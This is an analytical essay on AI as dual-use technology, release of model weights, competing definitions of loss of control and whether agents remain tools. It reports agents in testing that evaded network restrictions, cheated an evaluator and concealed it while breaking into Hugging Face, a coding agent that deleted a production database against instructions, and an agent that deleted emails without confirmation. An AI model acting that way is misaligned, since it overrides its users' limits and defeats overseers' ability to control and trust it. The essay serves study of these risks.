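# Dual-use technology and whether advanced AI can become uncontrollable after release

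## What do release, control and loss of control mean?

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, or both civilian and military ones. Artificial intelligence (AI) fits this definition, and people often argue that because AI is a tool, and any tool can do good or harm, the concern should be the people who hold it. *AI explained*, a guide from the United Nations' information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), expresses this idea by calling AI "neither inherently good nor bad", a view it credits to the UN's scientific panel on AI.

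The usual reply is that AI may differ from other tools because it may stop obeying anyone. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs that panel, made a version of this reply when the panel released its first report in July 2026. She told reporters that no expert can promise that the most advanced systems will follow people's instructions, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

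Both claims can be true because they concern different kinds of control. The argument about tools is about control over use, meaning the ability to decide who may use a system and for what. Ressa's reply is about control over behaviour, meaning the ability to direct, limit, correct or stop what the system itself does. Release means making a model available outside the organisation that developed it. It affects both kinds of control, and how it does so depends on what the developer gives up.

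### Weights, fine-tuning and agents

The AI models behind today's chatbots are very large sets of numbers, known as weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model on an enormous body of data. The model predicts the next piece of a text, or fills in a missing one, and a program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. The trained weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored as computer files, so anyone who has a copy and powerful enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer.

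Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far less data than the original training used. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Those refusals are a safeguard built into the model's weights, and more fine-tuning can undo them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says in its *Preliminary Report* that developers in poorer countries have adapted open models for crop-yield prediction and medical imaging, and that the same technique can weaken or remove safeguards against misuse.

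The panel defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals using the tools available to it. A language model by itself only turns input into output. In an agent, surrounding software reads that output, runs the command or opens the web page it specifies, feeds the result back to the model and repeats the cycle, sometimes for hours. An agent may read email, browse the web or write and run code with little human intervention. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* explains that an agent's errors can therefore have consequences beyond a single conversation.

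A developer can limit an agent by training limits into the model's weights or by having the surrounding system withhold tools and permissions. Publishing the weights releases only the model. The person who downloads it supplies the tools and decides what the resulting agent is allowed to access.

### Internal use, release and theft

Developers usually run a new model themselves first, for research, testing or their own engineering work. In a hosted release, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface without receiving the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Someone who steals the weights has the same thing a downloader would have, although theft is not a release.

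| Situation | Who can use the model? | Who can change it? | Who can watch it? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Hosted release | Anyone the developer admits | The developer; users only as far as it lets them | The developer | The developer, for all users at once |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | Every holder | Each holder, for their own copy | Each holder, for their own copy |
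| Theft of weights | The developer, the thief and anyone the thief supplies | Every holder | Each holder, for their own copy | Each holder, for their own copy |

The developer's control falls most between hosted and open-weight release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI rates the developer's ability to mitigate misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models and "almost none" for open-weight ones, since a developer cannot recall a published file. It gives the same low rating to open-source models, whose developers also publish components such as the training data. The panel also counts the developer's reduced control as a benefit to users, because sensitive data can stay local and no foreign company can revoke access.

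The theft row follows from the fact that weights can be copied. A thief has a reason to limit who gets the copy, so fewer people may end up with the model than after an open release. But the developer may not know who has it, or that a stolen copy exists.

The table shows who is in a position to act, but they may not act in time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had every means of watching those agents. But according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July.

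### How one kind of control can fail without the other

Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes away its refusals and has it write malware, a misuse the UN panel warns of. The developer has lost all control over use, but control over behaviour is intact because the model does what the criminal wants and stops when he closes the program. The argument about tools is right in a case like this, and the remedies involve access, policing and defence.

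The Hugging Face intrusion involved a loss of control over behaviour but not over use. OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, traces it mainly to a highly capable research model that the company kept for internal use and the public could not access. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and no human directed the individual steps. A developer can therefore lose control over a model's behaviour without releasing it, though release changes who has the means to regain control.

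The Indian Express describes two schools of thought about keeping control over a system's behaviour. One focuses on alignment, which means making the system reliably pursue the aims its developers intended. The other focuses on external control and security, which means placing restrictions around the system whatever its aims. When a model's weights are released, any alignment the model has goes with them unless somebody fine-tunes it away, but the developer's monitoring and network restrictions stay on the developer's computers.

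A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over how the model is used, but each new holder gains control over one copy. The developer's loss of control therefore does not necessarily mean that nobody controls the model. These two situations are conflated in much of the public argument and in some of the definitions.

### Competing definitions of loss of control

There is no generally accepted definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ on several points. Some apply only to systems more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some refer to control and others to oversight. Some also imply that the loss is permanent or nearly so.

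The UN panel defines loss of control broadly. According to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the panel's September 2026 brief says people have lost control once they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because both definitions include the word "reliably", they can cover a system that people can still sometimes stop, and neither requires the loss of control to be permanent.

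The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control more strictly. In the 2025 wording that Stix and colleagues quote, systems must "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This adds the conditions that nobody other than the developer has control either, and that there is no clear way to regain it.

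The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, offers a third definition. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a hypothetical state in which a system strays so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results. This definition depends on the operator's ability to control the damage as well as the system. The institute also lists seven warning signs, including deception, actions to avoid shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and sets out a scale of warning levels. Level 0 means that nobody has observed any of the signs. At Level 1 they appear only in research or controlled evaluations, at Level 2 isolated incidents occur in systems in ordinary use, and at Level 5 the control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures no longer work. The institute reports that all seven signs have already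 appeared in experiments or in deployment, but says that hard evidence of loss of control itself does not yet exist. These two statements are compatible only because the institute defines loss of control as the end state, and the signs are things that might lead to it.

Stix and colleagues take another route and replace the single threshold with three degrees. They rank events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun):

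- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. The authors do not count these as loss of control proper.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers the maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

To find the boundaries, they read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were detailed enough to estimate a cost in dollars. They placed these on a logarithmic scale on which $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100. For the line between Deviation and Bounded, they used a figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treats a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reach $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion,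 or 62 on the scale. None of the 12 scenarios fell below that line. Eight were Bounded, and four, all about extinction, were Strict.

The three degrees are useful vocabulary, but the measurement behind them is weak. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate on both axes. As a result, the graph cannot show an event that is mild but impossible to stop. The finding that loss of control begins above $1.4 billion also reflects the scenarios that writers on AI risk have chosen to imagine, which tend to be disasters.

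### What turns on the choice of definition

In 2025 a coding agent wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Stix and colleagues use the case to show how much official definitions of loss of control differ. Read literally, the European code's definition covers it, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but the International AI Safety Report's does not, because regaining control was simple. They class it as a Deviation in their own scheme. They also argue that the code cannot be intended to cover such cases, since it treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which requires a significant impact on the EU market. That seems the better reading of the code, though it means that the definition cannot be read on its own.

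The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify. "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," Russell said in November 2026, the Hindustan Times reports. But people did stop the activity, so it does not meet the International AI Safety Report's test of "no clear path." On the dollar scale of Stix and colleagues, it would be a Deviation unless the losses passed $1.4 billion. On the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, the controlled evaluation points to Level 1, but the agents also concealed their actions and harmed another company, which are marks of Level 4. The intrusion appears to meet the UN panel's definition for as long as it lasted, but the panel presents it as a warning of one route to loss of control. Whether AI has already escaped human control therefore depends partly on the definition used.

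A more important case for what happens after release is a hypothetical system that keeps running on computers nobody can reach but does only a few thousand dollars' worth of damage. It fully meets the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues' dollar measure would make it a Deviation, although they describe Deviations as easy to contain and this system is not. A scale of economic loss measures how much harm a system does, not whether anyone can stop it.

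The conditions that lead to loss of control are easier to agree on than the threshold for it. In a press release from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio, its other co-chair, names three: a misaligned goal (one that departs from what developers or users intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Open-weight release directly affects two of these, because anyone who holds the weights chooses the environment and can change the model's goals by fine-tuning. Stix and colleagues think a malfunction could also trigger loss of control, even without a misaligned goal.

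The definitions also have legal consequences. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report, and the European code requires developers to assess and mitigate its risk. A broad definition would fill such reports with incidents like an AI deleting a database, while developers using a narrow one could have nothing to report until it was too late to do much. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research proposes that laws attach different duties to each of the three degrees, which would avoid both problems if regulators could agree on the boundaries.

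Another objection is that this vocabulary helps companies avoid responsibility. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators risk building a company's defence for it if they concentrate on how a model behaved and neglect management's decisions and the environment the developer designed. They have a point about the Hugging Face case, where the UN panel's immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. But a company can be responsible for a system it failed to control, just as a dam's owner can be responsible for a flood. Saying that control over behaviour failed describes what happened without settling who should be held responsible.

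## Can any tool serve good or harm?

The idea that the same tool can do good or harm already shapes how governments regulate trade and research. "Dual use" began as an arms-control term for goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Pustovit and Williams (2008), in *Philosophical Aspects of Dual Use Technologies*, trace the term from the spread of know-how for weapons of mass destruction, through the conversion of military industries to civilian work, to its current, much looser sense. They note that the line between civilian and military blurred along the way because the defence industry can use an ordinary computer without altering it.

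*The Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes export rules that let companies ship dual-use technologies across borders for good purposes, often under heavy controls, but not where there is a significant potential for terrorist or criminal use. Officials therefore have to judge which purposes are good. Whether a use is civilian or military doesn't determine whether it is good, since vaccinating soldiers is a military use and most poisoners are civilians.

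In the life sciences, "dual use" came to contrast beneficial with harmful uses, especially after the anthrax letter attacks in the United States in autumn 2001. Resnik (2008), in *What is "Dual Use" Research?*, credits the US National Research Council with coining "dual use research" in 2003 for the problem of preventing harmful uses of biotechnology research. UK Parliament's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (2009) defines misuse as any unethical intended use of science, whether civilian or military. The dilemma is that nobody may know how to prevent misuse without giving up the benefits. The Biological Weapons Convention faces this problem because it bans states from developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows peaceful and defensive research. In basic biology, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Dual use in biology and biomedicine*, the same techniques may serve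 both the banned and the permitted work.

### Why definitions leave out the kitchen knife

A kitchen knife can kill, so a definition of dual use that counted every possible harmful use would cover it and most other kitchen utensils. Forge (2009) makes this point with scissors in *A Note on the Definition of “Dual Use”*. He argues that if a merely possible bad use were enough, the category would be "unmanageably large" and regulators could not do their job.

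Resnik argues that a definition of dual-use research should be neither too wide nor too narrow, though he does not propose one. Too wide a definition would burden scientists in harmless fields with paperwork over research that terrorists are very unlikely to use, while too narrow a definition would cause regulators to miss real dangers. His example is a 2005 article that modeled mathematically how an attacker could contaminate the US milk supply. The research involved no dangerous microbes or chemicals, so a definition based on a list of them would not have covered it. The US health department asked the journal not to publish the article, but the editors published it because they judged that it would help health agencies prevent or limit an attack.

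Resnik also questions a US biosecurity advisory board's definition, which covers research that one can "reasonably" anticipate others will misapply to pose a threat. He asks whether "reasonably" means any chance above zero, or 5%, or 10%, and whether a threat means one death or a hundred. The board didn't set these thresholds, which determine how much research the definition covers.

Forge argues that whether an item is dual use depends on the circumstances. He provisionally defines an item as dual use if weapons are not its main purpose and there is either a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will use it in an improvised one. A threat exists when some group intends the harmful use. Scissors are therefore dual use once their owner has passed through airport security, but not at home. Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate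 the supply of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, because it is also an ingredient of improvised bombs.

Forge also leaves out objects so widely available that nobody can control their supply, since listing them would achieve nothing. Once thousands of people hold an AI model's weights, nobody can control the supply of copies, so by this test there would be no point in classing the model as dual use, although it would be as dangerous as before. Forge distinguishes knowledge from objects. A government that fails to stop one shipment of fertiliser can still stop the next, but once people know how to make a weapon, they know it for good. Published weights are more like knowledge in this respect, so an assessment meant to affect publication has to be done before the weights are released.

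A narrow definition also has critics. According to Pustovit and Williams, European researchers usually treat duality as a feature of people's attitudes and social relations, so any technology might become dangerous in someone's hands. A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* argues that focusing on research "of concern" has led people to neglect less immediate misuses. Both points seem fair, but regulators with few inspectors still have to decide which laboratories to visit first.

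### The value-neutrality thesis

The European view comes close to the value-neutrality thesis, the claim that technologies are not good or bad in themselves, only in how they are used. Its most familiar version is the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people", which *On Guns and other Devices* attributes to the US National Rifle Association. Philosophers seldom defend the thesis explicitly. Heyndels (2023) names one clear exception, Joseph Pitt's *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”* (2014). Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, call Pitt's the best defence of the thesis, though they reject it. Pitt argues that values belong to people. Someone who examines a bridge will find steel and concrete but no values. The many people who planned, paid for and use the bridge also wanted different things from it, so it is hard to say whose values it would contain.

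In *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, Morrow (2013) states the thesis more precisely in order to refute it. In his version, a new technology can have bad consequences on balance only if its users have "vicious" preferences, or have "minimally decent" ones and act out of ignorance. A vicious preference is one that a person deserves condemnation simply for having, such as a wish to see an innocent person hurt. All other preferences are minimally decent, including those that reflect ordinary weaknesses like impatience or a lack of resolve about dieting. Under the same thesis, a technology can have good consequences on balance only if its users have minimally decent preferences, or have vicious ones and act out of ignorance.

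The argument for the thesis starts from the premise that an invention affects the world only when somebody uses it or reacts to its possible use. If the result is bad and the user knew it would be, then the user wanted something bad, and the fault lies in that desire. If the user did not know, the fault lies in ignorance, as with thalidomide, an anti-nausea drug whose makers and users did not foresee its disastrous side effects. This reasoning does not depend on the technology involved, so it appears to cover all technologies. Its weak step is the inference that users want the bad results they foresee, since a driver can know that a car pollutes without wanting dirty air.

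Morrow points out that even the Nazi gas chambers might be value-neutral under this definition, because nobody would have built them if there were no vicious people. Such a broad definition makes the thesis easier to defend but much less useful. If even a device built for mass murder can count as neutral, then calling a technology neutral doesn't help a government decide whether to permit it.

### Politics, purpose and decent users

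The best-known objection comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that the physical form of an object can settle a political question. He described low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly made too low for buses in order to keep out poor and Black people who had no cars. The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper later counted the story among the "urban legends" of their field. A neutralist can also reply that the story, if true, shows only that Moses was prejudiced. That reply explains where the effect came from, but a bridge too low for buses will go on stopping them after its planner is dead, even if nobody alive shares his views.

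Winner's mechanical tomato harvester is a better case because nobody had to intend the result. Morrow explains that the machine makes picking much cheaper for farms large enough to afford one. Those farms sell for less, and the market price falls. Small farmers who still pick by hand must then pick more tomatoes to earn the same hundred dollars, and many give up. The harvester therefore favoured large farms over small ones without any vicious user. It does not refute Morrow's strict version of the thesis, though, since cheaper tomatoes also benefit shoppers and the consequences may not be bad on balance.

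Other critics argue from purpose. Engineers design a landmine to injure people and a sea wall to protect them, so the purpose seems to belong to the object. Pitt's defenders can answer that the purpose was the engineers' and that an owner may use the object for something else. This is correct, but most owners will use it as designed. Morrow's own model explains why design matters even when it does not dictate use. An invention reduces the money, time or effort needed to reach some goal, and people tend to do more of what has become easier or cheaper. He imagines a website about political candidates. Well-funded interest groups will study it even if it is hard to use, but ordinary voters won't. Making it easy to use lets some voters benefit too. The designer's choice changes who gains power, although nobody's preferences have changed.

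Morrow's main objection is that decent users can cause harm too. Industrial equipment makes it easy to overfish a large fishery, which is difficult with traditional methods. Each crew gains by catching more than its share whatever the other crews do, and one crew that holds back loses income without saving the fish. The stock shrinks and everyone ends up worse off, though nobody wanted that. Similarly, television makes an evening at home more enjoyable, so people who overvalue immediate pleasure may give up learning an instrument or joining a local group, even though they would have gained more from those in the long run.

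A neutralist can reply that these preferences are morally bad, since the crews refuse to make a sacrifice for the common good. Morrow answers that morality cannot demand constant sacrifice, especially when one person's sacrifice would achieve almost nothing. He adds that even if such selfishness deserves blame, nearly everyone has some of it. Blaming only the users is therefore like blaming people's susceptibility for the harm a toxic insecticide does to them.

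The philosopher John Danaher, in a commentary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, is not fully persuaded by Morrow. He argues that a crew that understands how overfishing works and overfishes anyway deserves some blame. He also thinks Morrow's exception for ignorance makes neutrality too easy to establish, because some ignorance is itself blameworthy. These are good objections to Morrow's claim that the users are innocent, but they weaken the insecticide comparison less, because the fish disappear whether or not the crews deserve blame. Danaher also observes that the effect can encourage good behaviour. For instance, cheap monitoring makes it easier to enforce a fishing quota.

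The debate over whether technology is neutral is mostly about who is to blame for harm, but people often use it to draw conclusions about what should be allowed. Morrow says that rejecting neutrality does not by itself justify controls on research, since inventors cannot foresee most uses and the fear of punishment could stop useful work. Accepting neutrality does not rule out controls either. For example, a pharmacist may have to keep poisons locked up even though a murderer who uses them is to blame for the poisoning.

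Blaming the user does not clear everyone else of responsibility. In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, eds., 2013), Forge argues that scientists are responsible for what they foresee as well as what they intend. A physicist who improves the reprocessing of nuclear fuel for power stations, knowing that the same method yields material for bombs, cannot disclaim responsibility for the bombs. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, Williams-Jones (2026) similarly argues that debates about AI in health and biology concentrate on what researchers were trying to do and overlook the harms that arise as others circulate the research and find new uses for it.

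### Serving both ends unequally

A technology can serve both good and bad ends and still do much more of one than the other. In the early twentieth century, the German chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed an industrial process for turning nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Factories use ammonia to make fertiliser, and also to make nitric acid for explosives. Germany relied on the process for munitions in the First World War, when a naval blockade cut off its supply of nitrates from Chile. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (2008) estimated that nitrogen fertiliser was by then feeding nearly half of the world's population. Banning the process would make some explosives scarcer but leave billions of people without enough food, so governments regulate certain products instead.

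Smallpox samples are near the other extreme. Forge accepts that scientists might learn something from working on such pathogens, but he thinks the samples themselves have so little good use that they should be kept under guard and not called dual use.

In drug discovery, beneficial and harmful uses can depend on much the same knowledge. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment at a small pharmaceutical company whose AI model proposed new molecules and scored them, rewarding predicted medical activity and penalising predicted toxicity. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers changed the model to reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new molecules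 with high predicted toxicity.

Filtering the training data could not easily have removed the harmful use while keeping the useful one, because a model needs information about toxicity to avoid it. But the researchers made none of the molecules, and the scores were predictions. A person who wanted a weapon would still have needed to find a way to make one, obtain the ingredients and avoid poisoning themselves. The experiment shows that expert users could get harmful designs quickly, but not how much closer those designs would bring a less skilled person to a working weapon.

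Software has fewer steps between design and use. An AI system that finds flaws in computer code can help a company repair them or help a criminal break in. The criminal needs a way to turn the flaw into an attack and a target that has not yet repaired it, but no factory or scarce ingredients. But the company can repair a flaw once and send the repair to every customer. Which side gains more depends on how attackers and defenders compete.

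### The balance between offence and defence

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. One measure of it is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that in some contests, such as the search for software flaws, growth in both sides' investment or technology favours attackers at first and defenders later. A small increase in capability lets attackers exploit gaps in a defence, but with a large enough increase the defender can close nearly all of them.

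In a hypothetical example, an attacker and a defender use equally good AI systems to search a program that has ten flaws. Each side has the same chance, p, of finding any particular flaw, and the defender repairs every flaw they find before the attack begins. The attacker gets in if they have found at least one flaw that the defender missed. If each discovery is independent of the others, the chance of this is p × (1 − p) for a single flaw and 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰ for at least one of the ten.

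| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 99% | 9% |

Giving both sides a moderately better system helps the attacker, while giving both an excellent one helps the defender. But this result depends on the defender repairing flaws quickly. If the defender repairs only half of the flaws they find, the attacker's chance at the 99% level rises from 9% to 99.9%. An AI system that makes a large software company safer may therefore harm a hospital whose old equipment can't be updated. This is one argument for letting defenders use a powerful model first, which a developer can arrange by limiting access to its dangerous capabilities.

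In biology, defence is slower because vaccines take time to develop, test and manufacture. For some technologies, the balance between good and harm also depends on how often each use would arise. The EA Forum's *dual use* entry gives the example of a technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth, which someone could also use to push one towards it. Its value depends on how many dangerous asteroids there are, how likely it is that anyone with access would want to cause a collision, and the chance of an accident.

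### Weighing benefit against harm

Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, offers a method for comparing such risks and benefits in another chapter of the collection edited by Rappert and Selgelid. He defines a dual-use problem as a choice between options that affect the creation or spread of a scientific output that people could use well or badly. Anything that makes the good use more likely must also make the bad use more likely, and the right choice must be unclear. These last two conditions exclude the kitchen knife without a list of dangerous objects, because a shopkeeper who sells one rarely faces a hard choice.

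His method is to calculate expected value. This means listing the possible outcomes, multiplying the value of each by its probability, and adding up the results. He imagines a scientist who could find out how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. The knowledge has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of enabling a terrorist attack that kills 100,000. He treats the two events as independent, which gives four outcomes:

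| Outcome | Net lives saved | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 5,000 | 47.5% | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | −100,000 | 2.5% | −2,500 |
| Vaccine and attack | −95,000 | 2.5% | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0 | 47.5% | 0 |

Going ahead with the project has an expected loss of 2,500 lives, while abandoning it has an expected value of zero. By this calculation, the scientist should not go ahead, even though the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack.

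In this example, nobody else could make the discovery. Douglas recognises that in practice someone else might, so holding back does not eliminate the risk. The proper comparison is between the risks with the project and the risks without it. For an AI model, this means counting the benefits and harms that its release adds beyond those of existing models and other sources.

Suppose a company's release of a model would bring $50 million in benefits and add a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million, so the benefits exceed it by $40 million. Now suppose the possible loss is $1 trillion instead. The expected loss is then $1 billion, which exceeds the benefits by $950 million. In both cases the model almost certainly does good and no harm. To justify the release in the trillion-dollar case, the added chance of disaster would have to be below 1 in 20,000. It is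 hard to see how anyone could tell that from 1 in 1,000 for an event that has never happened.

Douglas counts the gains and losses to everyone, not only to the person who decides. A company that collects much of the $50 million, but would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a trillion-dollar disaster, has a reason to release the model even when the expected losses to everyone exceed the gains.

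Douglas considers six objections to his method, including that the numbers are uncertain, that no single scale captures everything of value, that people's estimates are biased, and that a careful calculation may not be worth the effort. He thinks expected value can still serve as an imperfect guide, or as a standard for judging simpler rules. For example, an expert committee might do the calculation and set regulations for individual scientists to follow.

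The remaining two objections are more fundamental because they challenge the idea that the option with the highest expected value is always the right choice. If publishing a result has an equal chance of producing a good worth 100 and a harm worth −100, its expected value is zero, the same as not publishing. Someone who thinks it right to avoid risk would not publish. Many people also believe that a harm another person deliberately causes should count for less in the scientist's decision than a benefit the scientist intends. This is a more modest version of the argument about tools. It might justify giving a terrorist attack less weight in the calculation, but to leave the attack out altogether, one would have to say that a foreseen disaster gives a developer no reason to hesitate.

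Douglas leaves open whether these objections succeed. He proposes starting from expected value and requiring anyone who departs from it to justify doing so. That seems reasonable for the release of AI models, provided that people show how the answer changes with their assumptions. A single figure would hide that the trillion-dollar case depends almost entirely on a probability nobody has measured.

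### How much harm does a model add?

Researchers can sometimes measure one part of the calculation directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted practical tasks representing the main steps of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI language models and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference well within the range of chance.

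This is better evidence about added harm than a written test of a model's knowledge, because participants had to physically do the work. It counts against the claim that models available in mid-2025 could turn a typical beginner into a capable virologist. But the AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, so the models may have helped with parts of the work.

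The trial was too small to rule out an important effect on completing the whole sequence. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The result is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step, and developers have released more capable models since. In the expected-value calculation, a low success rate among beginners is not reassuring if the possible loss is so large that a small increase in the chance of success would outweigh the benefits. The trial also did not test what an AI system might do without a user's instruction.

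## Is an AI agent still a tool?

According to the argument about tools, users deserve credit for the good they do with a tool and blame for the harm. That works well for a hammer, which moves only when somebody swings it. But when a user gives an AI agent a task, the agent plans the steps and carries them out. It may take a step that the user never asked for and would have forbidden.

According to TMTPost (2026), the AI agent OpenClaw deleted more than 200 important emails in early 2026 without confirmation from its user, Summer Yue, who directs AI safety and alignment work on Meta's superintelligence team. She had instructed it to confirm before acting, and she had to rush back to her computer to stop it. Nothing suggests that the agent's developers or an attacker wanted the emails deleted either.

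### Misuse, accident and misalignment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish several ways for AI to do harm in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Misuse involves a person who means to do harm. In an accident nobody does, and the system fails to work as designed. In misalignment, the system follows its design or its user's command, but the design or command did not capture what that person intended. An agent could empty an inbox in any of these ways:

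| Type of harm | How the agent might come to delete the emails | Who wants them deleted? | Specific remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it | The attacker | Screen incoming text |
| Accident | A software fault drops the user's instruction to ask first | Nobody | Repair the software |
| Misalignment | The agent still has the instruction, but its training rewarded finishing jobs more than stopping to ask | Nobody | Change the training |

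Someone who saw only the empty inbox could not tell which of these had happened. The cause is sometimes mundane. TMTPost also reports that Qu Jiangfeng, a Chinese developer, was using an AI system to clean up project files in January 2026 when a space in a file path made the system act on the wrong target. The loss was permanent.

Withholding permission to delete emails is a precaution that covers every row of the table, because an agent without that permission cannot delete them for any reason. In The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine* (2026), Ramarao Kanneganti, chief technology officer of Aganitha AI, says the "crucial distinction is between giving an agent information and giving it authority". Yue's agent had the authority to delete emails, and the instruction to check with her first turned out to be a weak control.

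### The case that agents remain tools

People build agents, set their goals and grant their permissions, so it is natural to trace what an agent does back to people. *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026), by a scholar of technology law and ethics, does this by arguing that software with a fixed goal and no stated limits will predictably try every option, and that computer scientists have known this for decades. The title refers to a 1983 film in which a teenager starts what he thinks is a video game on a military computer that can launch nuclear missiles. Yue's case doesn't fully fit this argument because she did state a limit. But she stated it in words the software could fail to follow, and a restriction on the agent's permissions would have been harder to get past.

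Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, gives a philosophical reason for keeping responsibility with people. She thinks that the behaviour of computer systems meets four of the five traditional conditions for moral agency, but that they fail the other because they have no mental states. Even if they could be described as having mental states, she argues, they would lack "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom. Johnson still considers computers morally relevant because, unlike rocks or rivers, they have a purpose that people built into them. She therefore wants moral judgement to cover the designer, the system and the user together.

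Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and call it "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their account, loss of control would take two steps. Capable systems would first gain power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings, and would then act against human interests. People who worry about superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, mostly try to prevent the second step through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first by limiting the power that people give to these systems.

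Narayanan and Kapoor would keep AI agents under control with methods from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker stops a system when it crosses a preset limit, such as ten deletions in a minute. Designers can also make actions reversible, for instance by having an agent move emails to a bin instead of erasing them. Narayanan and Kapoor see little use in having a person approve every action, because usually either the approver stops checking them or the company loses business to a less careful rival.

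They expect companies to adopt such controls partly because AI that makes too many errors is bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did better than the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence. They also expect organisations to give a system important work only after it has succeeded at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

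The Hugging Face intrusion exposed a gap in this argument because the agents did their damage during testing, before anyone had trusted them with important work. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026), the two researchers acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They maintain that known methods would have prevented the intrusion. But they say that controlling agents is not a solved problem, and that the methods will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in them.

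### Behaviour that nobody specified

Critics of the tool view accept that people build agents but deny that people specify everything an agent will do. A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program, whereas a developer who trains a model sets a measure of success, and training adjusts the weights until the model scores well on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong.

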